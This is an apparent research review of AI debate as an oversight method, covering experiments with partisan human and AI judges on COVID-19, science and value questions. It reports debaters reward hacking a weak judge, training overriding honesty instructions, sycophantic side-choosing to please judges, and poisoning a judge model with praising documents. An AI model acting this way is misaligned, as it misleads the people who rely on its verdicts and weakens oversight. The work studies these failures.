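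In Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges giving in too easily looks like a bigger problem than judges resisting a consultant who disagrees with them, which the paper suggests happens often. When the judge was right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge gave in about half the time (61% for mainstream judges and 39% for sceptics). Both groups agreed with the consultant about half the time at the start, but by the end mainstream judges agreed with it in 78% of their sessions and sceptics in 67%. Perhaps people who doubt official advice about vaccines also doubt AI advisers, which would have made the sceptics harder to mislead here.

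These judges were quite willing to change sides, but in consultancy they did so for bad reasons as well as good ones. Adding an opponent made them more selective about when to switch, without requiring anyone to become more open-minded. At least on these questions, then, the debate protocol can provide some of the cooperation that debate needs from its judges.

The consultancy sessions also show how much cooperative advisers would help. In the COVID-19 sessions in which the consultant happened to argue for the truth, accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, about 14 points above the 70% that judges reached after a debate. When the consultant argued for a falsehood, accuracy fell from 61% to 37%, about 33 points below debate. A truthful consultant corrected 75% of mistaken judges when it spoke alone, while debates corrected only 45%. If developers could guarantee honest advisers, adding an opponent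 who defended the false answer would make judges less accurate. They use debate because they can't guarantee this, and the judge can't tell which kind of adviser she has.

Having an opponent also affected how confident the judges were. On obscure science questions, consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

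Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and what turns out to be true. A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than always saying 50%. Even after debates, judges who said they were more than 80% sure tended to be overconfident.

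Developers could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to train on. Carro and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on verdicts from everyone who read a debate about a claim before judging it, including people who later discussed it in groups. Accuracy was 61.3% across all these verdicts and 74% among those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left little more than a quarter of the verdicts. People who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than the others, but this difference could have been due to chance.

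The method may work less well with partisan judges. A judge who feels sure after a debate about exascale computing has probably found one side's evidence convincing, but a judge who has campaigned against a policy may have been sure about it before the debate. Selecting the most confident verdicts could then select the most partisan judges, and training on those verdicts would teach the debaters to appeal to them.

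### Questions of value

Neither experiment with human judges included questions about values. Carro and colleagues say they wanted topics with a verifiable answer on which laypeople would also have some prior beliefs. These aims conflict because people tend to have stronger beliefs about polarised political subjects, which often lack a verifiable answer. They name only one earlier debate experiment with subjective questions, and it measured the debaters' persuasiveness instead of the judges' accuracy. They plan to study subjective questions in a separate paper with other measures, such as bias and fairness.

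The two experiments therefore leave a gap. One had judges with real loyalties, but many of its claims did not threaten those loyalties. The other had judges with false beliefs, but on subjects that nobody campaigns about. A vaccine sceptic who learns that a vaccine works may have to admit that her side was wrong, whereas learning that supersonic airliners existed requires no such admission.

On factual claims, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from abandoning correct answers, but it is also unclear what that benefit would amount to on questions of value. Judges changed their answers in about 26% of the COVID-19 debates, compared with 37% of the consultancies, and according to the answer key, many of the changes debate prevented would have been mistakes. If the same happened in a debate about how much more a low-paid worker's lost half-hour should count than a bus passenger's, judges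 would mostly keep their initial weighting. The opposing debater might have protected them from a misleading argument, or they might have ignored a good one, and an experimenter who saw only the verdicts could not tell which.

Some experiments have come closer to such questions by measuring opinions instead of accuracy. Shi and colleagues (2024) had language models stage debates between several personas on controversial issues, to see whether reading them would reduce confirmation bias. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates shifted people's beliefs no more than an ordinary presentation of retrieved information, but they did act as a buffer for people strongly prone to bias. The debates were meant to inform readers, so nobody had to choose a winner and no debater was rewarded for winning.

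*This House Debates AI* did have people choose winners. The language model Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, where speakers argue for and against a motion. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the speakers were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally did better than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but only about as well on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality.

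The raters also gave their own position on the motion before and after the debate. Their opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the model or the human. Good arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have judged the arguments by their conclusions, picked the side they already leaned towards, and become surer of it. An experimenter could start to separate these explanations by giving the weaker arguments to the side a rater favours and checking whether the rater still declares it the winner.

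## What debaters learn to argue before an opinionated judge

The raters in *This House Debates AI* picked winners, but nobody trained the model on their choices. In debate training, every verdict affects how the debaters argue next time. If raters favour the side they already lean towards, a model trained on their verdicts would learn which side to take with people like them, and which arguments they like.

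### What a verdict teaches

Suppose developers train Alice on verdicts from many people like the resident who campaigned against the congestion charge. Alice can argue for the charge by presenting vehicle counts from a trial, which wins over 20% of these judges, or by saying that people from outside the city would pay most of it, which wins over 30%. At first she uses the second argument in one debate out of ten. Training makes successful arguments more likely. In a simple model where each round multiplies the odds of using an argument by its success rate relative to the other's, the odds of the second argument grow by half each round. After ten rounds, Alice uses it 86% of the time.

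The calculation is the same whether or not outsiders would pay most of the charge. If they wouldn't, Bob can say so, and the argument may then win less often than the vehicle counts do. But the argument also implies that costs matter less when they fall on outsiders, and Bob can't refute that with a survey. If judges like that idea, Alice will learn to appeal to it.

### Who defends the unwelcome answer

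A debater that can choose its answer can win more easily by taking the judge's side from the start. This is a form of sycophancy, which means trying to win people's approval by telling them what they already believe. As in the earlier example of the partisan judge, two debaters that choose freely can both end up arguing for a popular falsehood. On a question of values, both might call the charge unfair and compete on eloquence.

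Experimenters can prevent this by assigning the sides, or by letting one debater choose and giving its rival the other side.

| How the debaters get their sides | Who defends the answer a partisan judge dislikes? | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter assigns both | One debater, always | Arguing persuasively for either side |
| One debater chooses and the rival gets the other side | Usually the rival | Choosing the judge's side, for the debater who chooses |
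| Both choose freely | Possibly nobody | Choosing the judge's side |

Assigning the sides guarantees that the judge hears the unwelcome answer, but the debater may still not learn to argue for it well. Suppose training compares eight attempts at the same speech and reinforces the ones that win. If each attempt has a 10% chance of winning, all eight lose 43% of the time. At 2%, all eight lose 85% of the time. When they all lose, the verdicts don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Graded verdicts would help. If the resident reports that Alice's argument raised her estimate from 10% to 31%, training can reinforce that argument even though the resident still thinks Bob is right.

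Assigned sides also limit the debate to the answers the experimenter thought of. If Alice must say that the charge is fair and Bob must say that it is unfair, neither can say that it depends on how much the low-paid drivers' time matters. If one debater can choose its answer instead, the judge still hears both sides, but that debater learns to pick the judge's answer. Developers who later ask the trained system for its own answer, with no opponent present, may get the judge's opinion back.

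### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether language models choose sides in this way, before their experiment with human judges. They started with 300 subjective questions, of which 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times, and then again in different words. They discarded every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

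This gave them what they call a relatively weak measure of each model's beliefs. It also removed the questions on which models waver, which may include some of the hardest dilemmas. Some of the remaining questions are hardly controversial, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have.

The researchers then wrote descriptions of judges who would probably disagree with the model. For example, if a model ranked duty above retribution, they described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked it to choose which side to defend.

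All four models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed likely to hold, but rarely changed sides when the researchers asked the same question without describing a judge. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Having an opponent had no consistent effect. The two OpenAI models changed sides more often in debates, while Claude and Gemini did so more often as lone consultants.

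These models tailored their answers to the audience without any debate training. They were instructed to win, so their choices don't necessarily show dishonesty. But debate training also rewards winning, so it would probably strengthen this tendency if judges vote for the side they already favor.

The experiment can't show whether changing sides worked, because the debaters were trying to please a judge who was described to them but never decided a debate. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave all the verdicts and was instructed to be analytical and objective.

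Each debater made three statements of about 200 words. The researchers measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picked a debater's answer, and had each pair of models debate in both directions. With simultaneous statements, o3 beat Claude Sonnet 4 in 61% of debates, GPT-4o in 69% and Gemini in 80%. On the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, o3 scored +110.7, Claude +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3.

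All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view than when they argued against it. When the debaters took turns, Claude was almost as persuasive as o3 if both were defending what they believed, and fell behind mainly when it argued against its own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate's central assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters' views. In simultaneous debates, it gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favored the same side, whichever models were debating and whichever side each defended. If an AI judge tends to share the opinions of AI debaters, a debater will win more often when it says what it believes, even if it argues no better. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that AI judges rate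 claims more highly when they agree with them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using only questions on which the judge and the debater disagree.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments the same debater had written for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments *against* the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also picked the argument for the debater's own view as less aggressive about 54% of the time. If GPT-5-chat held similar views to the debaters, a preference for its own opinions should have led it to favour the other arguments, so such a preference would not easily explain these results. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people. Or perhaps a debater with the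 less popular side needs more evidence.

A judge who rewards polish and citations might reward a debater for saying things it doesn't believe. This matters most on value-laden questions, where the judge has no answer key and may rely on how good the arguments seem.

### Does it help to speak second?

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models, every pairing except o3 against Gemini. A judge with no preference would have given the second speaker about 145 wins in each pairing's 290 debates, and 165 or more only about 1% of the time. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge was biased towards the second speaker, who had the last word.

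The design allows another explanation. The first speaker always chose its side, and the second got the other. The researchers reran each debate with the models in the opposite order, but the new first speaker also chose its own side. If both models chose the side that suited the imaginary judge, the first speaker defended that side both times. The second speaker then defended the view the models had originally held, which the actual judge may well have shared.

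The second speaker's advantage may therefore come partly from the first speaker's sycophancy towards an absent judge. The debates in which the two models chose opposite sides test this better, because each model kept its side when the order changed. If the second speaker also won most of those, speaking order would be the better explanation. In training, a bias towards the second speaker would reward debaters for something other than the quality of their arguments, so simultaneous statements are safer until someone has tested this.

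### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Carro and colleagues studied existing models without training them further. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. In the baseline condition, the model, Alice, presented its solution with no opponent. In the debate condition, a second copy, Bob, criticised the solution and earned whatever share of the reward Alice did not.

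Without an opponent, Alice's rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. With Bob present, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Bob's presence raised the peak by only two points, but it also kept her accuracy near that peak, whereas without him it fell as training continued. This matters for questions without an answer key, because developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

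In two other versions, training overrode the debaters' instructions about whether to cooperate. In one, the researchers told Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions and criticises only serious flaws. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, and he behaved just like a Bob told to attack. In the other, they told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, because correct solutions won more votes.

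In both cases, the reward overrode the instruction. This helps when the judge usually rewards the truth, since training can correct a debater that starts out dishonest. But if a partisan judge rewards agreement, the same process could make an honest debater dishonest. Developers therefore can't make debaters cooperate just by asking them to if the judge rewards something else.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her. He improved only slowly, even though the subject was mathematics and the judge had no political loyalties. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately when he judged them himself, so the difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent.

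Training with an opponent doesn't remove the risk of manipulation either. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate but the critic also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of Bob's criticisms to keep the debate balanced, and think that without such restrictions debaters would probably learn to exploit current judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a related problem without debate, in which models trained on tasks with no checkable answer learned to impress AI judges with misleading outputs.

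Researchers can also test a judge's verdicts before training on them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did this on code and logic problems, with five pairings of a strong model and a weaker judge. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed solution made the judge's verdicts substantially more accurate in three pairings and had no clear effect in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is valuable for training, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat its mistake. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge became much less likely to check the solution once a critic had given an opinion. It summarised that opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings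 are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes sense that an opponent helps only if the judge checks what the opponent says.

A claim about how much low-paid drivers' time matters is hard to check in this way, so the resident can easily treat it as just Alice's opinion. A critic who is free to agree might also decide it is safer to endorse the resident's view.

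Kenton and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to value judgements, because a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery when there is no objective answer. They call this the most important question their work leaves open.

### How far a single AI can move political opinions

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that most people shift their views, at least when they hear only one side. If partisan judges never shifted theirs, debaters could learn only to agree with them.

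In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to imagine they were mayors dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. The question is value-laden because the right division depends on what matters most. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then revised it. The researchers had made some of the chatbots liberal and others conservative, without telling the participants.

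Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot cut education spending by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to a liberal chatbot cut public safety spending by 6.6 points and raised education spending by 5.0. Participants who noticed the bias were apparently no less affected by it. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, a very old model now, and newer models are much more persuasive.

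*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a single persuader. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised participants' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while AI raised it by about 13. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

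The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05).

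These findings suggest that a debater could win by making more claims than its opponent has time to check. Word limits, which most debate experiments already use, should reduce that advantage. The findings also show why an opponent might be useful, since a person who can't recognise a false claim alone may recognise it once someone points it out.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A debate judge gives a verdict immediately, when the effect is largest, so training would reward arguments that convince the judge at the time, even if the judge would no longer be convinced a few months later. That is the wrong thing to reward if the correct answer is what the judge would believe after long reflection. Developers could ask some judges for a second verdict after several weeks and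 check whether it matches the first, though a change may also mean that the judge forgot a good argument.

How much an AI persuades people also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by only about one percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because in ordinary life people don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument. But a debate judge does, so the larger figure is probably the better guide to what a single debater could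 do.

A judge also knows that both debaters want to persuade her, which may make her more careful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment. But wariness may reduce the influence of good arguments as well as bad ones.

Averages may also hide the judges who matter most here. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The conversations suggested that moderate, open-minded people were easiest to convince, while some people with more extreme views became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The researchers describe this finding as exploratory, but if it is right, debaters trained with a mixture of judges would learn to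 persuade the moderates and agree with the rest, whenever they could tell them apart.

### What an opponent would change

If two debaters each moved a judge by 13 points in opposite directions, she would end up where she began. Debate can lead judges to the truth only if the debater arguing for it has some advantage over the other.

A single persuader does not seem to have that advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But a later correction reversed the effect on participants who had heard the case for the conspiracy. This is close to a debate in which the honest side speaks last. The study doesn't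 show what would happen if the dishonest side could reply, or if participants had already been committed to the theory.

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues is a more direct test, because its debate judges heard both sides. The judges became more accurate, so the true side had an advantage on those factual claims.

The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues allows a rough comparison on subjective questions, though only with an AI judge. When the judge heard a single consultant, it picked its usual side 77.7% of the time. Consultants argued for each side equally often, so if the judge always agreed with those on its usual side, those on the other side must have won about 45% of the time. In debates, where the judge always heard both sides, the side it usually rejected won only about 15% of the time. The opponent therefore seems to have kept the judge closer to its original opinion,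 much as opponents stopped human judges from abandoning correct answers about COVID-19. But the subjective questions had no answer key, so it is unclear whether this was an improvement.

Honest debaters might help more than an extra opponent. Costello and colleagues found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But they did not reward the model for winning, and Kenton and colleagues found that training can override such an instruction. To keep debaters honest, the judge would have to penalise inaccurate statements even when they favour her own side.

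An accuracy rule also has less effect on arguments about values. Bob can give the resident only true figures and still argue that the drivers' lost half-hours matter more than anything the bus passengers gain. If she already believes that, he can win with that argument, and Alice can't show that it's false.

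## AI models as judges of contested questions

Bob can win with that argument because the judge is a resident. An AI model doesn't drive to work, belong to a party or have neighbours to face, so developers might hope to avoid the problem by using a model as the judge instead.

AI judges would also save time and money. The human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took about 11 minutes per claim, and the researchers paid people about $16 an hour for the survey that selected the judges. At those rates, a million verdicts would take people about 183,000 hours and cost roughly $3 million. For their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models, roughly 150 times as many as from people.

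But an AI judge can have opinions too. It acquires some in training, and developers can give it others through instructions. Experimenters have tested both kinds.

### GPT-4o in the role of a vaccine sceptic

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of their human judges and had it judge debates on the same COVID-19 claims. Each profile listed the person's age, gender, politics, religion and education, and their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions, such as whether vaccines are safe and effective.

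GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when both it and the debaters had seen a profile, and 77.3% when only it had. Without a profile, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges (70.1%) and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B (70.7%).

The experimenters told debaters who saw the profile to use it to their advantage and to put winning before "absolute honesty". This did not make the judge less accurate, which is mildly reassuring. But the experimenters had assigned the sides, and nobody had trained the debaters on this judge's verdicts.

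Surprisingly, the profiles raised accuracy even though half of the human judges were sceptics with mistaken beliefs. GPT-4o's instructions may explain this, because the version with a profile included stricter rules about evidence. The judge was to count a point as verified only if the debater also gave its source, and to challenge claims without one. Both debaters had sources to cite, but the researchers had found accurate sources much more easily than misleading ones, so strict rules could have favoured the truth. The researchers could test this by keeping the strict rules and removing the profile.

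After debates, the profiles also did little to make GPT-4o judge like the people they described. Its verdicts matched the human ones 66.1% of the time with a profile and 67.9% without. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated, because both would be right in 55% and both wrong in 6%. The same calculation without a profile gives 58%. Agreement therefore exceeded these baselines by about five points with a profile and ten without. In consultancy, however, profiles raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

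Developers can't rely on GPT-4o to play vaccine sceptics as debate judges. After debates, it agreed with the real sceptics 64.8% of the time when given their profiles and 70.4% of the time without them, though that difference could be chance.

### Judges with an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same questions about obscure science that they had given people, and Claude Opus 4.5 again played both debaters. Some judges just answered before and after the debate. Others first received a true or false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, based on about 200 verdicts per model in each condition.

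| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Without an assigned belief, the models answered most questions correctly before debate, so debate could help only a little. Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. Claude's decline narrowly missed significance (p = .068).

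Debate corrected some models that held a false belief and made others worse. GPT-5.2 behaved like the biased judges in the earlier calculation, whose opinions moved apart as they heard the same arguments. Claude's verdicts moved in the same directions, but neither change was significant (p = .50 with a true belief and .13 with a false one). The changes were larger, and significant before correction for multiple tests, when the question after the debate was about a different claim on the same topic. In that case, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with a true belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% with a false one.

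The percentages are precise enough to calculate how often Claude changed its answer. With a false belief, it corrected 13 of its 172 initially wrong answers (8%) and gave up 23 of its 26 initially right ones. People who held the false belief on their own corrected 13 of 36 wrong answers (36%) after reading a debate.

A lone consultant had the opposite effect on Claude. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when Claude's existing belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false, probably because Claude tended to defer to whoever was speaking. In a debate, one speaker always defended the belief Claude already had. An opponent stopped people from abandoning correct answers, but also seems to have made Claude less likely to correct its mistakes.

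Smaller models had a simpler weakness, a bias towards whichever side spoke first. Without an assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% before debates to 47.5% after them. Its accuracy after debates was 67.7% when the correct argument came first, but only 27.3% when it came second. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.3% and 42.4% in the same two cases. Experimenters can balance out this bias by presenting every debate in both orders, but that doesn't make the judges any better at following the arguments.

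### Why the two experiments differ

GPT-4o was a judge in both experiments, and the results for this model roughly agree. When Carro and colleagues assigned it beliefs, debate raised its average accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9%, a significant improvement. Some of the apparent conflict between the experiments therefore comes from including other models.

The choice of model can't fully explain the difference in results, because both studies also used Qwen2.5-7B. On COVID-19 claims, it scored 19 points higher after debate than after consultancy. On obscure science, its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 58.6% after debates, although the drop was not statistically significant.

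The two experiments gave judges very different instructions. In the science experiment, judges had to rely only on their assigned belief and the debate, and ignore their general knowledge. In the COVID-19 experiment, a judge with a sceptic's profile still had to be objective and determine the truth, and nothing stopped it from using its general knowledge, so GPT-4o could play a vaccine sceptic and still use information about cloth masks from its training data.

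The beliefs assigned to the models were also more closely related to the questions than people's existing beliefs were. A model assigned the belief that reliable supersonic aircraft don't exist has almost been told how to answer a question about banning supersonic passenger flights. A person's distrust of vaccines is much less useful for predicting their answer on whether flight helped bats resist viruses. The models' first answers fitted their assigned beliefs 87% of the time, while people's fitted their existing beliefs 67% of the time.

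Another difference is that the debaters could cite web pages in the COVID-19 debates but had only prior knowledge to draw on in the science debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge must revise a belief. Repeating the COVID-19 debates with a ban on general knowledge would show how much the instructions matter.

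### Does an instruction create an allegiance?

Unlike the resident, who opposes the congestion charge because she cares about the drivers and has campaigned for them, Claude had no comparable reason to believe that supersonic aircraft don't exist. It was told to answer "authentically from this perspective", but also that it could change its mind if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found these instructions contradictory, so the 8.1% accuracy may partly reflect obedience to the first instruction.

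In another experiment, each person judged alongside two models. At each stage, the accuracy of people with true and false beliefs differed by 27 to 32 points, while the gap for the models was 62 to 66 points. An instruction can therefore make a model stick to a mistake more firmly than a person sticks to an ordinary misconception. These people had no stake in the subject, however, so the experiment doesn't show how the model compares with a committed campaigner.

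Carro and colleagues also tried to change smaller models by keeping part of their internal activity close to a pattern associated with a certain character, such as someone afraid of flying. By itself, this produced the intended false answers only 34% of the time in Llama and 37% in Qwen, much less often than written instructions did.

### Opinions from training

An opinion acquired in training may resemble a person's allegiance more closely, because the model brings it to every debate it judges without being prompted. Zahraei and colleagues had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of short arguments on a seven-point scale. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a score of 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither contains an argument. Across harmful claims and misinformation, agreement with the model's beliefs raised the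 average score of a bare assertion by up to 3.4 points.

In 88% of the analysed cases where a bare assertion scored 5 or more, the model noted that the assertion lacked evidence but still scored it highly. Telling models to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed did not fix this, and made the bias worse in more than a third of conditions.

Seven of the models also judged debates in which both speeches had the same structure. Gemma-2-9B scored the debater on the true side 2.2 points higher, GPT-4o mini 2.1 points higher and OLMo-3-7B 0.4 points higher. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning before scoring increased its gap to 2.9.

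If the aim is a true verdict, a judge who knows that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19 should use that knowledge. But the verdict then comes from what the judge already knew and not from the debate, so this can't help on questions where the debaters know more than the judge. On questions of value, a model that judged this way would just give its own opinion.

To test whether the bias reflects truth or training, Zahraei and colleagues invented a scientist, Soriel Anvik, and trained OLMo on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect. These are the most extreme examples, and the average shifts were between one and two points. Since there were no facts about Anvik to learn, the shifts can only have come from the documents.

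### Neutral until asked to judge

Ordinary chatbots often decline to take sides on politics, which might suggest they would be impartial judges. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models and ten sets of questions people disagree on, including moral dilemmas, cultural norms and unsolved scientific problems. Each model answered the questions directly, with "debatable" as an option. It also compared two short opposing answers and judged three-round debates between two copies of itself. When judging, it could declare a tie.

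The table shows how often each model was neutral on 100 public controversies, such as whether a US programme protecting some undocumented immigrants is good for the country.

| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two short answers | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 64% |
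| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 37.5% |

Scoring the two answers separately didn't restore neutrality either. GPT-4o gave them equal scores only 23% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the balance people see in a chatbot's answers may be a facade. GPT-4o also often chose a side when answering directly if it had no explicit neutral option.

The table also shows a result more favorable to debate, which is that all five models declared more ties after a full debate than after two short answers. The sides' replies to each other may have helped the models credit the merits of both.

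A judge can pick a winner without taking a side, though. The judges were told to compare answers on helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and one answer may simply have been better written. Radharapu and colleagues also swapped the debaters and found that the rate of ties depended almost entirely on the judge. Across all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties 8% to 11% of the time whichever model was debating, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 62% to 65% of the time. They infer that judges keep their initial stance, but a steady rate of ties doesn't show that the same side kept winning. The verdicts are better evidence. In moral dilemmas, for example, the judges often favoured whatever saved the most lives.

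All of these judges are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. But the chatbots looked neutral because they could decline to pick a side, and a standard debate makes the judge pick a winner.

### Who chooses the judge?

Suppose the city council lets a model judge the debate about the congestion charge, and Alice wins. Bob's supporters can reasonably ask who chose the model. The verdict may have depended on how heavily the model weighs a minute of a low-paid worker's time, and by choosing the model, the council would have chosen that weighting without discussing it.

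Human judges also have values, and somebody has to choose the judges. But the council could draw residents by lot to get judges with different loyalties, whereas a single model applies the same weighting of values to every case. Its developer can also change that weighting without the public knowing. Zahraei and colleagues warn that training a model on documents praising an ideology could bias its verdicts in a way that ordinary tests of ability would not detect.

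The test suggested earlier, changing which party proposed the charge, would detect a model that favours a party. A model that always adds up minutes and ignores who loses them would still pass, because its verdict would be the same whichever party proposed the charge.

Choosing a model that always declares a tie would not help either, since a tie favours Bob just as waiting does. Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers will sometimes want a model to take a stand on a disputed question, and that developers in different regions may want different stands. Their example is alcohol, which is legal in some countries and not in others.

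The council could better answer the objection by making the choice openly. It could vote on how much a low-paid worker's minute should count, publish the figure and instruct the judge to use it. Claude's obedience made it a poor judge of supersonic aircraft, but it would be useful here because the model would be applying a value that residents had chosen and could challenge.

The choice of model could still affect which facts the judge accepts. When Zahraei and colleagues gave models an authoritative document supporting a claim that contradicted their training, Gemma-2-9B overrode the document 90% of the time and OLMo-3-7B 19% of the time. The claims were misinformation, so overriding the document led to the right answer. But if a model had learned outdated information about who drives into the city, it might dismiss Alice's travel survey in the same way.

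## Panels of judges and rules that tolerate judge error

A council that doesn't trust a single resident or AI model to judge the congestion-charge debate could have several judges vote. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. His jury theorem assumes that each judge is equally likely to be right and that their mistakes are unrelated. If seven such judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, and with 101 judges this rises to about 98%.

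Voting can also lower accuracy. If the seven judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 29% of the time, and with 101 judges the figure falls to about 2%. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions both effects when discussing whether teams of people would judge debates better than individuals. A vote amplifies whatever ability the judges already have, as debate itself does in Irving and Askell's threshold model.

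### When the judges share a side

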